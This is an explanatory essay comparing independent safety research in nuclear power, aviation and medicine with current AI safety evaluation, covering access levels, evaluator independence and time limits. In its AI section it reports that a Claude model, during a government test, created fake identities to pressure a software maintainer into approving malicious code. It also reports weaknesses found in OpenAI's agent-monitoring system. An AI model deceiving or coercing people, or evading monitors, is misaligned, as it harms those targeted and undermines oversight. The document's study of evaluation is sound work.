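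The utilities were probably right about the breakers. But the example suggests that buyers will pay for reliability only until failures stop costing them money, which may be well short of what the neighbours of a nuclear plant would choose. Owners and neighbours share an interest in preventing many accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, wrecked the owner's reactor while releasing little radiation. Their interests differ most over very rare accidents that would take expensive changes at every plant to prevent, because each owner would certainly pay for the changes and would probably never have the accident.

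Operators also hold the licences. A utility benefits from research that exposes a defect in a component it has not yet bought. Once the component is installed in its plant, the same research may lead the NRC to order a repair or a shutdown. The utility then has some of the same reasons as a vendor to prefer favourable findings, although it still needs accurate ones to keep the plant running.

EPRI pools some research through owners' groups, in which utilities with the same kind of equipment pay for work on a shared problem, sometimes with a reactor vendor or a foreign utility as a partner. In 1985 EPRI managed about $16 million of this work on top of its ordinary nuclear budget. More than half was for steam generators, the large heat exchangers whose thin tubes were corroding. Another group worked on cracking in the pipes of boiling water reactors.

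The groups raised the money and set the agenda, and EPRI ran the projects. Utilities without the problem did not have to pay, and the arrangement brought in foreign utilities, which could not join EPRI at the time. The drawback is that the companies choosing the research question would also have to pay for the repair. But they could hardly ignore corroding tubes, and a vendor acting alone would have had less reason to share its findings with all of them.

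### The budget then and now

The nuclear division spent about $65 million in 1985, only about a third of it on safety. Most of the rest was meant to make the plants more economical, for example by keeping them running for more of the year. The National Academies committee noted that this work could also make the plants safer.

In 2025 EPRI's total revenue was $510 million, and the nuclear programme accounted for 36 per cent of its expenses. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s, so the budgets compare as follows:

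| | Mid-1980s | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI's nuclear spending | $65 million (1985) | $184 million (2025) |
| The same in 2025 prices | About $195 million | $184 million |
| NRC research | $109 million (1986) | $66 million (2026 budget) |
| The same in 2025 prices | About $320 million | About $66 million |

The comparison is rough. EPRI's recent figure includes $62 million for its share of general management, and more of its members are now foreign. The NRC's two figures also cover slightly different things. Still, it is fairly clear that the gap has narrowed. In the mid-1980s the regulator spent about five times as much on safety research as the utilities did through EPRI. If a third of EPRI's nuclear spending still goes to safety, the two now spend about the same, but that share is only a guess from a 40-year-old proportion.

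EPRI also seems to do more of the work itself than it did in 1985. In 2025 outside services and professional fees were $53 million, about 29 per cent of nuclear spending, and nuclear staff cost almost as much. The 1985 breakdown covered only contracts, so the exact size of the change cannot be calculated from these figures.

### Supplying evidence without arguing the case

After the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up two bodies. The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, inside EPRI, first analysed the accident and then studied safety problems common to many plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta inspects plants and promotes high standards of operation. The National Academies committee wrote that INPO "disclaims conducting research". A researcher at EPRI might ask why a certain type of valve keeps failing, whereas an INPO team would ask whether a particular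 plant maintains its valves properly.

The two kinds of work still support each other. In the 1980s INPO ran a national database of equipment failures, at a cost of about $1.4 million a year. Plant owners could look up a component's history, and analysts could use the records to spot early signs of an accident or estimate how likely one was.

EPRI has tried to keep its research apart from the industry's lobbying. Its "cardinal principle", according to *Industry self-regulation*, was that it did not negotiate with the NRC for any licensee. When utilities wanted to persuade the agency of something, a utility, an owners' group or an industry committee would present the case, and EPRI would supply the technical evidence and explain how its researchers had produced and reviewed it. When the NRC considered rules on core melts after Three Mile Island, the utilities set up a separate project, with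 its own computer models, that also represented them before the agency. In its early years EPRI also refused to supply expert witnesses to either side in contested proceedings, though by 1978 it was reconsidering how to make its expertise available to public commissions.

This principle probably makes EPRI's work more believable, since its staff do not have to defend a position they have already taken in public. It does less to protect the NRC from selective evidence. The utilities that pay for the research also decide which results to cite, and a utility asking for a rule to be relaxed has no reason to submit a study that weakens its case unless the agency asks for it.

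### One set of data, two sets of conclusions

Direct cooperation between EPRI and the NRC is a partial remedy because it lets the agency see the data as they come in. The two signed their first general research agreement in 1997 and renewed it several times, most recently in September 2021. Weiss (2021), in *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement*, reported that the renewed agreement was non-binding, provided no funding and would run to 30 September 2026. There seems to have been no public announcement of another renewal. If the agreement lapsed, the two could still fund experiments together, as they did before 1997, but they would have no agreed rules on independence.

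The best-known such experiment is older than the agreement. If a reactor core melts through its steel vessel, it falls onto the concrete floor and can eat into it. Operators could flood the space with water, but a solid crust might form on top of the melt and keep the water away from the hot material underneath.

The Melt Attack and Coolability Experiment (MACE) tested this with two-ton melts, and the partners shared the cost. Callan lists the partners as the NRC, EPRI, the Department of Energy and ten international organisations, so each got the results of a programme costing about $13 million for its $1 million. Smaller tests would have been cheaper, but a crust may behave differently when it spans a wider pool.

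If a test shows that water removes a good deal of heat before the crust hardens, a utility might conclude that flooding is an adequate response and that its plant needs no new equipment. The NRC's staff could start from the same temperatures and depth of eroded concrete, ask whether a crust would behave that way across the much wider floor of a real plant, and decide that the utility should assume less cooling. Because both sides accept the measurements, they can argue about how well the results apply to a real plant, which is the uncertain part.

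The agreement between the NRC and EPRI is meant to keep their conclusions separate. It bans joint interpretation, and EPRI may not act as an adviser to the NRC or imply, without the agency's written approval, that the agency endorses a study. Taking part in a project does not commit the NRC to any decision on rules or licences. Either side can leave a project with 30 days' notice, and the other can continue alone and control the later results.

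Even with these safeguards, the partners design the experiment jointly, and mutual interest is one criterion for choosing a topic. If they agree to test only moderately severe conditions, the NRC's independent interpretation of the data will not show what happens in worse ones. A regulator can fill that gap with its own follow-up tests if it has the money, and the 1997 draft expressly let either side pay the same contractor or laboratory for further work.

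The rules on publication have also become tighter. Under the 1997 draft, the NRC and EPRI could each publish joint results as they judged appropriate, and only contractors needed permission. A later rule requires both sides to approve any release of data before the final report. Caution is reasonable because early data often contain errors, but the change lets an industry body delay a public agency's account of an experiment that taxpayers and licence holders helped to fund, though not the agency's use of the data.

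### Agenda, safety and access

Critics of a body like EPRI can point to how it promotes itself to its members. Its *Nuclear Sector Value Briefing* (2025) is mostly about money. One American nuclear fleet saved $24 million by delaying replacement of the motors and gears that open and close valves, after EPRI's analysis showed they would last longer than their rating implied. A new method of monitoring pumps saved a utility about $500,000 in maintenance. Members supplied the figures, and EPRI did not check them.

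None of this shows the research is wrong. An accurate estimate of how long a part will last helps with both safety and profit, and replacing sound equipment has risks of its own. The concern is which estimates get made. Utilities have an obvious reason to pay for studies of parts that may last longer than expected, but less reason to look for parts that may be wearing out early, unless failures have already begun to cost them money.

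EPRI can point out that its programme includes much safety work. It keeps about $20 million worth of test samples, which the industry uses to check its methods of inspecting reactor components, as federal rules require. A single utility would struggle to justify such a collection, and it would make little sense for each to build its own. Other research helps plants find ageing parts before they fail, and one Chinese operator reported a 30 per cent cut in radiation dose during a maintenance shutdown. The NRC can also study hazards that the utilities neglect, though that argument was stronger in the 1980s.

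Starr responded to suspicions about the results themselves by saying that his board had never asked him to hold back a technical finding. He said this in EPRI's own magazine while he was still EPRI's president, so it is weak evidence, though he had insisted on independence before taking the job. Nobody seems to have measured whether EPRI's studies favour its members, as Cochrane's reviewers did for drug companies. That would be hard, because few independent groups have tested the same components under the same conditions.

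A simpler complaint is about access to the reports. In 1981 EPRI said the public could have its technical information on request. It now sells some of its reports, and members with multi-year contracts receive credits towards buying research material. When EPRI lends the NRC a proprietary report for a joint project, it can submit an affidavit explaining why the agency should withhold the report from the public. If the two set up an electronic reading room, NRC staff may read the documents there but not print, save or download them.

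The usual defence of restricting access to EPRI's reports is that companies would stop paying if everybody could read the results for free. EPRI's accounts give this some support. Sales of reports and royalties together brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue in 2025, so the restrictions matter mainly as a reason to join. The law also requires some of them. In 2023 EPRI told the Department of Energy that it had misclassified certain products covered by nuclear export controls, which had let members see material they were not authorised to see. The restrictions do not apply to the final reports of joint projects with the NRC.

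Still, the restrictions most affect people outside both the industry and the regulator. NRC staff can study a proprietary report before they rely on it, but a university engineer or campaign group that doubts the calculation may have to buy the report or go without. They have few other sources. EPRI's nuclear programme works with the owners or operators of nearly 85 per cent of the world's commercial reactors, so most of the companies with the data and experience to challenge its findings also help pay for them.

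EPRI's research can have a considerable effect on licensing. The institute counts it as a success that a company applying to build a demonstration reactor cited an EPRI report on an advanced type of fuel, and that the NRC accepted the fuel sections of the application without asking any technical questions. This is partly how the system should work, since the NRC can review such a report once and later applicants can rely on it without repeating the work. But several reactor designs may then depend on one industry study and on how well NRC staff understood the fuel when they reviewed it.

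## What have outsiders found that manufacturers missed or kept back?

When several reactor designs depend on one industry study, it matters whether anyone outside the industry would notice a mistake in it. Outsiders have sometimes recognised dangers that companies missed or did not act on, as the researchers who doubted Vioxx did. These cases don't show how often this happens, because people remember the outsiders who turned out to be right. Estimating a rate would also require counting the outside studies that found nothing, the warnings that proved false, and the faults that companies fixed before anyone else heard of them, and nobody keeps a list of these.

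A single case can still show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happens. It helps to find out who already knew about the danger, who had the power to act, and what the outside work added.

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a minor fault interrupted the flow of water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let steam out of the cooling system, but then it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

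The operators judged how much water the system held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally contains water with steam above it. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The new steam pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core boiled dry and was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck, if the operators had not cut the flow.

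Something very similar had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve.

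Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), wrote a memo about a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant. He warned that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core, and he urged the company to give operators clear instructions. Colleagues who dealt with B&W's customers wondered whether leaving the emergency cooling pumps on might overfill the cooling system. They passed the question to another manager, and the company had still not settled it when the accident happened. According to the President's Commission, the warning "fell between the cracks". B&W also knew that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times before the accident, but it had not told its customers.

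Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company that was buying B&W reactors, had the same concern. He analysed what would happen if the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell. B&W received his report in April 1978 and took nine months to respond. The NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also received his analysis, and an NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. Neither B&W nor the NRC warned the utilities.

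B&W could have written to every company that ran its reactors, and the NRC could have ordered those companies to change their instructions, but Michelson could do neither. B&W already had Dunn's memo, so Michelson's analysis was more a second reason to act than new information.

The President's Commission blamed a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised important safety issues and studied them to some extent, but nobody carried them through to a decision. It also criticised the industry and the NRC for focusing on large pipe breaks. The Rasmussen Report, a major government study of 1974, had already found that leaks of about the size at Three Mile Island were much more likely than large breaks and could be just as serious. The Commission calculated from it that the industry should have expected such an accident by 1979, but the NRC had not used the study systematically in its reviews.

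Even a letter from B&W might not have reached the control room at Three Mile Island. Analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports of problems at other plants. The reports could then take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on the subject.

The Commission thought that heeding Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident. That seems right, because the instruction he wanted was simple and addressed the operators' decisive mistake. It is harder to say how badly B&W's system worked in general, because engineers at a reactor company raise many concerns and nobody has counted how many seemed as serious as Dunn's but turned out not to matter. None of the nine earlier stuck valves had led to disaster, which must have made the next one look harmless.

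The case is awkward for both sides of the argument about who should do safety research. The manufacturer's own engineer found the danger, so the research inside the company was good enough, but the company did not use it. Moving the research outside would not have been enough either, since Michelson was outside and neither B&W nor the NRC acted on his work. He needed either a right to a prompt answer or a way to reach the operators without going through the manufacturer or the regulator.

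### Independent accident investigation

President Carter set up a commission two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. Its 12 members included a professor of nuclear engineering, the president of the steelworkers' union and a resident of the nearest town, and its staff took more than 150 formal depositions in six months. Other investigations had blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the operators had made the decisive mistakes, but it traced their confusion to poor training, unclear procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off within minutes. It held the utility, its suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for these shortcomings. The NRC also investigated itself, but it had an obvious reason to focus on the operators' mistakes.

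Aviation has a permanent independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created it in 1967 and separated it from the Department of Transportation in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, because the board might have to criticise the department. The manufacturer's engineers help collect the facts, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) divide the work on their joint experiments in much the same way.

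The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, but it may refuse to follow them. This is a weak power, though it is more than Michelson had. The larger limitation is that the board usually starts work after people have died.

### Inert gas in fuel tanks

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris as TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited. Air-conditioning units beneath the tank had warmed the fuel, which made the vapour easier to ignite, but investigators could not establish for certain where the spark came from.

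Manufacturers and the FAA had relied mainly on keeping sparks and hot surfaces out of fuel tanks. The NTSB also wanted to make the vapour nonflammable, for example by filling the empty part of the tank with nitrogen (inerting). Engineers had studied inerting since the late 1940s, and military aircraft used it to survive gunfire. But according to Air & Space's *Safer Fuel Tanks*, the military systems were heavy and expensive and needed a lot of ground support, so they did not suit most airliners.

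The FAA (1997) asked for public comment on four of the board's recommendations and said it was not considering any regulation at that point. It then turned to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which the industry and others advise it on new rules. Lopez reported that the committee's 1998 proposals fell far short of what the board wanted. A second group studied inerting and in 2001 judged it too expensive, according to Aviation Week's *Fuel tank inerting not worthwhile, ARAC working group tells committee*. The group recommended more research and no new rule.

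Organisations from outside the industry also took part in reaching this verdict. The cover of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Team Reports* (2001) lists ten organisations. Five represented manufacturers, airlines and oil companies. The others were two unions, the American and European regulators, and NADA/F, which represents victims of air disasters. NADA/F dissented from the recommendation.

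The FAA's technical centre in New Jersey then did the research. Cavage and Morrison, in *Development and Testing of the FAA Simplified Fuel Tank Inerting System*, explain how its engineers reduced the amount of oxygen that had to be removed. Air is about 21 per cent oxygen, and military systems usually aimed for about 9 per cent in the tank. In tests with various ignition sources, the FAA found that anything below 12 per cent was enough to prevent an explosion.

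The system has few moving parts. It takes compressed air that the engines already supply to the aircraft, cools it to about 180 degrees Fahrenheit, and passes it through three modules of bundled hollow fibres. Oxygen escapes through the fibre walls more easily than nitrogen, so the gas that comes out of the far end is mostly nitrogen and goes into the tank. A valve controls the flow. When it is nearly closed, the system produces a little gas with only 5 per cent oxygen, which suits taxiing, climbing and cruising. During the descent, the rising pressure outside pushes air into the tank, so the operator opens the valve to get much more gas, at about 11 per cent oxygen.

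The engineers tested the system on a retired 747 on the ground, an A320 lent by Airbus, and the NASA 747 that used to carry the space shuttle. On the ground it performed 10 to 20 per cent better than predicted from the manufacturer's data for the modules, although in some tests it used more engine air than expected. Someone had to adjust the prototype by hand throughout the flight, but it showed that an airliner could carry such a system.

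In February 2004 the FAA announced plans to require inerting on 3,800 Boeing and Airbus airliners. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2005) dealt with a nitrogen system that Boeing had developed for the 747. The FAA issued the final rule in July 2008, 12 years after the crash. According to Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008), airlines had nine years to modify 2,730 existing aircraft. The rule limited how flammable a tank could be and let the companies choose the technology.

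In this case nobody kept a danger secret, and the basic remedy was decades old. The outside work lowered the estimated cost of that remedy. Boeing's quick progress suggests that it could have built a practical system earlier, but it had little reason to try, because proving that inerting was cheap would have helped the FAA impose a rule on Boeing's own customers.

The FAA had help from several aviation companies and used a commercial technology that the Defense Department had studied in the 1980s. It was also partly following the advice of the group that judged inerting too expensive, which had asked for more research. Asking for research is an easy way to postpone a decision, but this request produced results because the FAA had its own engineers, laboratory and old 747.

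The NTSB's investigators had recommended removing flammable vapour from every fuel tank, but the FAA, the regulator, concentrated on centre tanks with a heat source nearby. AviationPros' *Federal Agencies Disagree over Need to Eliminate Vapors* pointed to a Boeing 727 whose wing tank had exploded at Bangalore. Boeing put inerting systems in both the centre and wing tanks of its 787.

### ALLHAT

In medicine, outsiders have often been most useful when they asked questions that no company wanted to pay to answer. By the 1990s, doctors could treat high blood pressure with diuretics, which make the body shed salt and water and had been sold cheaply for decades, or with several newer, more expensive types of drug. To get a newer drug approved, its maker had to show that it lowered blood pressure, but not that it prevented more heart attacks than a diuretic did.

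The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, paid for a trial to find out. The Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial, or ALLHAT, enrolled 42,418 people aged 55 or over with high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease, at 623 centres in North America. Recruitment began in 1994 and the trial ended in 2002. According to *Risk of hospitalized and non-hospitalized gastrointestinal bleeding in ALLHAT trial participants*, the trial assigned 15,255 people to the diuretic chlorthalidone and about 9,050 to each of three newer drugs, amlodipine, lisinopril and doxazosin. The diuretic group was larger because the researchers compared each of the other groups with it. A trial with three such comparisons is most efficient when the shared group is about 1.7 times (the square root of three) as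 large as each of the others.

The main outcome was a fatal or non-fatal heart attack or other death from coronary heart disease. Over six years it affected 11.5 per cent of patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone, 11.3 per cent on amlodipine and 11.4 per cent on lisinopril, according to *Timeline of History of Hypertension Treatment*. The relative risk for amlodipine compared with chlorthalidone was 0.98, with a confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.07, so any advantage of amlodipine in preventing these events was probably no more than about 10 per cent. Only a very large trial could estimate the difference this precisely, and this one recorded 2,956 such events.

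The newer drugs did worse than chlorthalidone on some other outcomes. Heart failure developed in 10.2 per cent of patients on amlodipine and 7.7 per cent on chlorthalidone. Strokes occurred in 6.3 per cent of patients on lisinopril and 5.6 per cent on chlorthalidone. The researchers stopped the doxazosin part of the trial early, after an average of 3.2 years, because those patients had more cardiovascular events, particularly heart failure. Doxazosin had been on sale in the United States since 1990. ALLHAT, like Merck's VIGOR trial, had no placebo group, so it could not show whether doxazosin caused heart failure or was just less effective than chlorthalidone at preventing it.

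Before ALLHAT, nobody knew these answers, including the manufacturers, who had little reason to look for them. The makers of the newer drugs could lose sales if the diuretic did as well. A company selling a cheap generic diuretic could not expect to recover the cost of such a large trial, because doctors could prescribe a competitor's version. Doctors, patients and insurers would all gain from knowing, but none of them could easily organise the trial.

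Some critics doubted the comparison with lisinopril. Blood pressure in that group was about two points higher on average than in the diuretic group, and the extra drugs that doctors could add did not combine with lisinopril especially well. About 35 per cent of the patients were Black, and drugs like lisinopril tend to lower blood pressure less in Black patients when used alone. These are fair objections to treating lisinopril as inferior for everyone, but they are weaker support for patients paying more for it as a first treatment. *Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality* reports that the results formed a major part of the 2003 national treatment guidelines.

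Pfizer, which made amlodipine and doxazosin, supplied both drugs for the trial and paid part of its cost. Both drugs did worse than the diuretic at preventing heart failure. This result fits Nejstgaard's first study, since Pfizer did not run the trial.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Pilots and air traffic controllers know about many mistakes that never cause an accident, but they may have good reasons to keep quiet about them. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit Mount Weather in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew and the controller misunderstood each other. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their company, which had no system for telling other airlines. Similarly, the crew who survived an MCAS fault the day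 before the Lion Air crash had learned something the next crew needed to know.

The FAA ran its own reporting programme for about a year with little success, because it also punished pilots for breaking its rules. A pilot who reported a mistake might be giving the agency evidence of a violation. According to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, the FAA saw that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, and it asked NASA to run it. NASA did research, had no power to punish anyone, and wanted the reports for its own studies of human error.

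The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA funds it, and NASA receives the reports, removes details that could identify the people involved, and analyses them. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA may not disclose this to the FAA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Linda Connell, who later directed the system, told the pilots' association AOPA that the offer of immunity had caused a "significant bureaucratic battle" inside the government.

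In its first three months, the Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports. Charles Billings, the NASA doctor who helped to design it, reported that his team had sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards and received 108 replies. Someone was taking action on 70 of the 130 bulletins, which is a good record for an office that cannot order anyone to act. But some of those hazards may have reached the FAA by other routes, and nobody knows how many accidents the bulletins prevented. By the time *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* was published, the system was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, mostly from pilots.

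In this case pilots knew about the danger when the manufacturer and the regulator did not, and airlines and the FAA could act only if pilots reported it. NASA helped mainly because pilots trusted it. But once NASA has removed the names from the reports, the FAA cannot ask a pilot further questions. The reports also cannot show how common any error is, because a pilot who might face a penalty has a much stronger reason to file one than a pilot who simply noticed something odd.

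## Who does AI safety research now, and with what access?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System relies on pilots, who see dangers first-hand and can report them to someone outside their airline. In AI, employees of the company that trained a model, its developer, are the first to see it. The most capable models have closed weights, meaning that the developer does not release the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Outsiders can study such a model only as far as the developer permits, so who does safety research depends a good deal on whom developers give access to.

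### Who does the work

AI developers' safety teams test models before release, study how to stop them misbehaving and build systems to monitor them in use. The company pays for this research, designs it, holds the data and decides what to publish. It also normally decides whether the results justify releasing the model.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many leading developers invest substantially in safety, but say the details are largely hidden from outsiders. Some co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. But one of those organisations, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has direct experience of the problem. In 2026 it planned to check how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic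 dropped the check before METR reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR is one of a small group of outside evaluators that developers invite to assess their models. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and acknowledges that these companies also give it model access and free tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for use). Evaluators design their own tests, but developers often have input on the write-up. When METR examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, it drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). Some evaluators are paid, and Brundage and colleagues call for an urgent search for payment models that would make auditors less dependent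 on the companies they audit.

METR (2025) described three main lines of work: measuring capabilities, assessing risk and testing monitoring methods. It intended the results to help companies manage risk and governments track it.

Government institutes need the developers' cooperation but not their money. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department, and grew out of a taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both test frontier models and develop ways to measure their risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet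 4.5. Anthropic disclosed that, during a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute's investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

University groups mostly study publicly available AI products and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They choose their own questions and publish freely, but they rarely see unreleased models or companies' internal tests.

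AI also has an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It mainly develops shared safety practices for its members. That year it also launched a fund for outside research with several philanthropists, but the fund started at just over $10 million, so the Forum is far from comparable to EPRI as a research funder.

The table gives the usual answers to the five questions about independence. Particular agreements differ.

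| | Developer's safety team | Invited evaluator | Government institute | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer | Donors or the developer, which may also supply free use of the model | Taxpayers | Public and private grants |
| Who designs the study? | The developer | The evaluator, within the time and access the developer allows | The institute, within similar limits | The group, using whatever is publicly available |
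| Who holds the data? | The developer | The developer holds the model and records; the evaluator holds its test results | The developer holds the model and records; the institute holds its test results | The group holds its results, and the model too if the weights are open |
| Who decides on publication? | The developer | The evaluator, often after the developer has reviewed or redacted the text | The institute, under its agreement with the developer | The group |
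| Who judges the result? | The developer | The evaluator gives an opinion; the developer decides on release | The institute gives an opinion; the developer usually decides on release | Other researchers; the developer need not respond |

### What each kind of access allows

Anyone with an account can question a released model. But the developer's filters may block a dangerous question, or the model may refuse it, so the researcher cannot tell whether the model could have answered it. Usage limits may also prevent the researcher from asking often enough to get a reliable result.

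Charnock and colleagues divide the deeper kinds of access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can question the model before release and read its answers. The developer may also switch off the filters, supply a version without refusal training, or show the reasoning the model writes out before answering. These extras make it much easier to tell whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it.

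An evaluator with black-box access can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that answer, and would need to ask about 30,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Grey-box access can shorten that search. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing among them. An evaluator who can see those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer of n tokens without waiting for the model to produce it:

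P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, and each later p is the probability of that token given the ones before it. The result covers only that exact wording, so the evaluator still has to think of other ways to phrase the same thing. Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not, which gives a better idea of the worst the model could do.

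With white-box access, an evaluator can read a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a question, and its gradients, which show how a small change inside the network would alter the output. The evaluator can then search directly for a change that draws out hidden behaviour, instead of guessing which questions might. They can also check whether an internal pattern associated with lying is active. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning had missed.

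A developer can offer much of this remotely, on its own computers, without handing over the weights. When researchers hold the weights, however, the developer cannot alter or withdraw the model, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later.

Answering questions about the company itself requires access to its records and staff. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting live systems, but that METR had not verified this. Questioning a model from outside would not have revealed the weaknesses, because they were in the company's monitoring.

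Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. METR had ten to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, during which it could question the model and read its reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A drawback of longer evaluations is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

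Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels. They think nobody can yet reach the highest level, at which auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

### The developers' case, and the replies

Anthropic made part of the case for in-house research in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), arguing that some serious problems might appear only in very capable systems and that some safety methods work only on large models. A developer has those models before anyone else. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that a company can already be using a model internally to help build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

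However, developers can share unreleased models if they choose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Since developers have new models first, evaluators have a reason to work with them, and developers have a poor case for excluding evaluators.

Computing power is harder to share. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who loosely estimated that AI companies can spend 10,000 times as much as everybody else on running models. Some safety questions concern what thousands of copies of a model do together, and outsiders may be unable to afford the experiments. Free tokens help, but an evaluator that depends on them risks losing them if it annoys the company that provides them.

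In-house researchers can also talk every day to the people who trained the model, and pick up tacit knowledge that never reaches a report. The way to share that knowledge is to have outsiders work in the building, as the laser laboratories did. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also encouraged its staff to tell the METR employees what they would tell colleagues working on the same risks.

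The developers' security argument is stronger. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also create security risks. METR (2026) reported that in March of that year attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator with grey-box access might work out parts of a model's design from its probabilities, and that one who visits several companies might unintentionally carry know-how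 between them.

They think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own computers, having evaluators work on site and using accounts that expire. That seems right for most studies, although every safeguard takes up staff time. The argument is less convincing for commercial secrets, since an evaluator who learns how a rival trains its models cannot forget it.

Only the developer can change a closed model. An in-house researcher who finds a fault can retrain the model to see whether the fault goes away, while an outsider can only report it. This is a strong reason for developers to have large safety teams, but a company may still fail to act on what its researchers find, as Babcock & Wilcox's handling of Dunn's memo showed.

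Outsiders can retrain an open-weight model, remove its safeguards to see how well they held, examine its internals and publish everything, without anyone's permission. Research on open-weight models supplied much of the evidence that white-box methods find things that questioning a model does not, and developers could apply the same methods to closed models. Open-weight models are also worth studying in their own right, because any user can modify them in the same ways.

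The strongest open-weight models are less capable than the strongest closed ones, so outside researchers will be late to study dangers that appear only in the most capable models. Developers of open-weight models also often keep the training data private. Studying an open-weight model reveals nothing about the filters around a closed model, or about whether the closed model's developer takes warnings seriously.

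### METR's assessment of Anthropic

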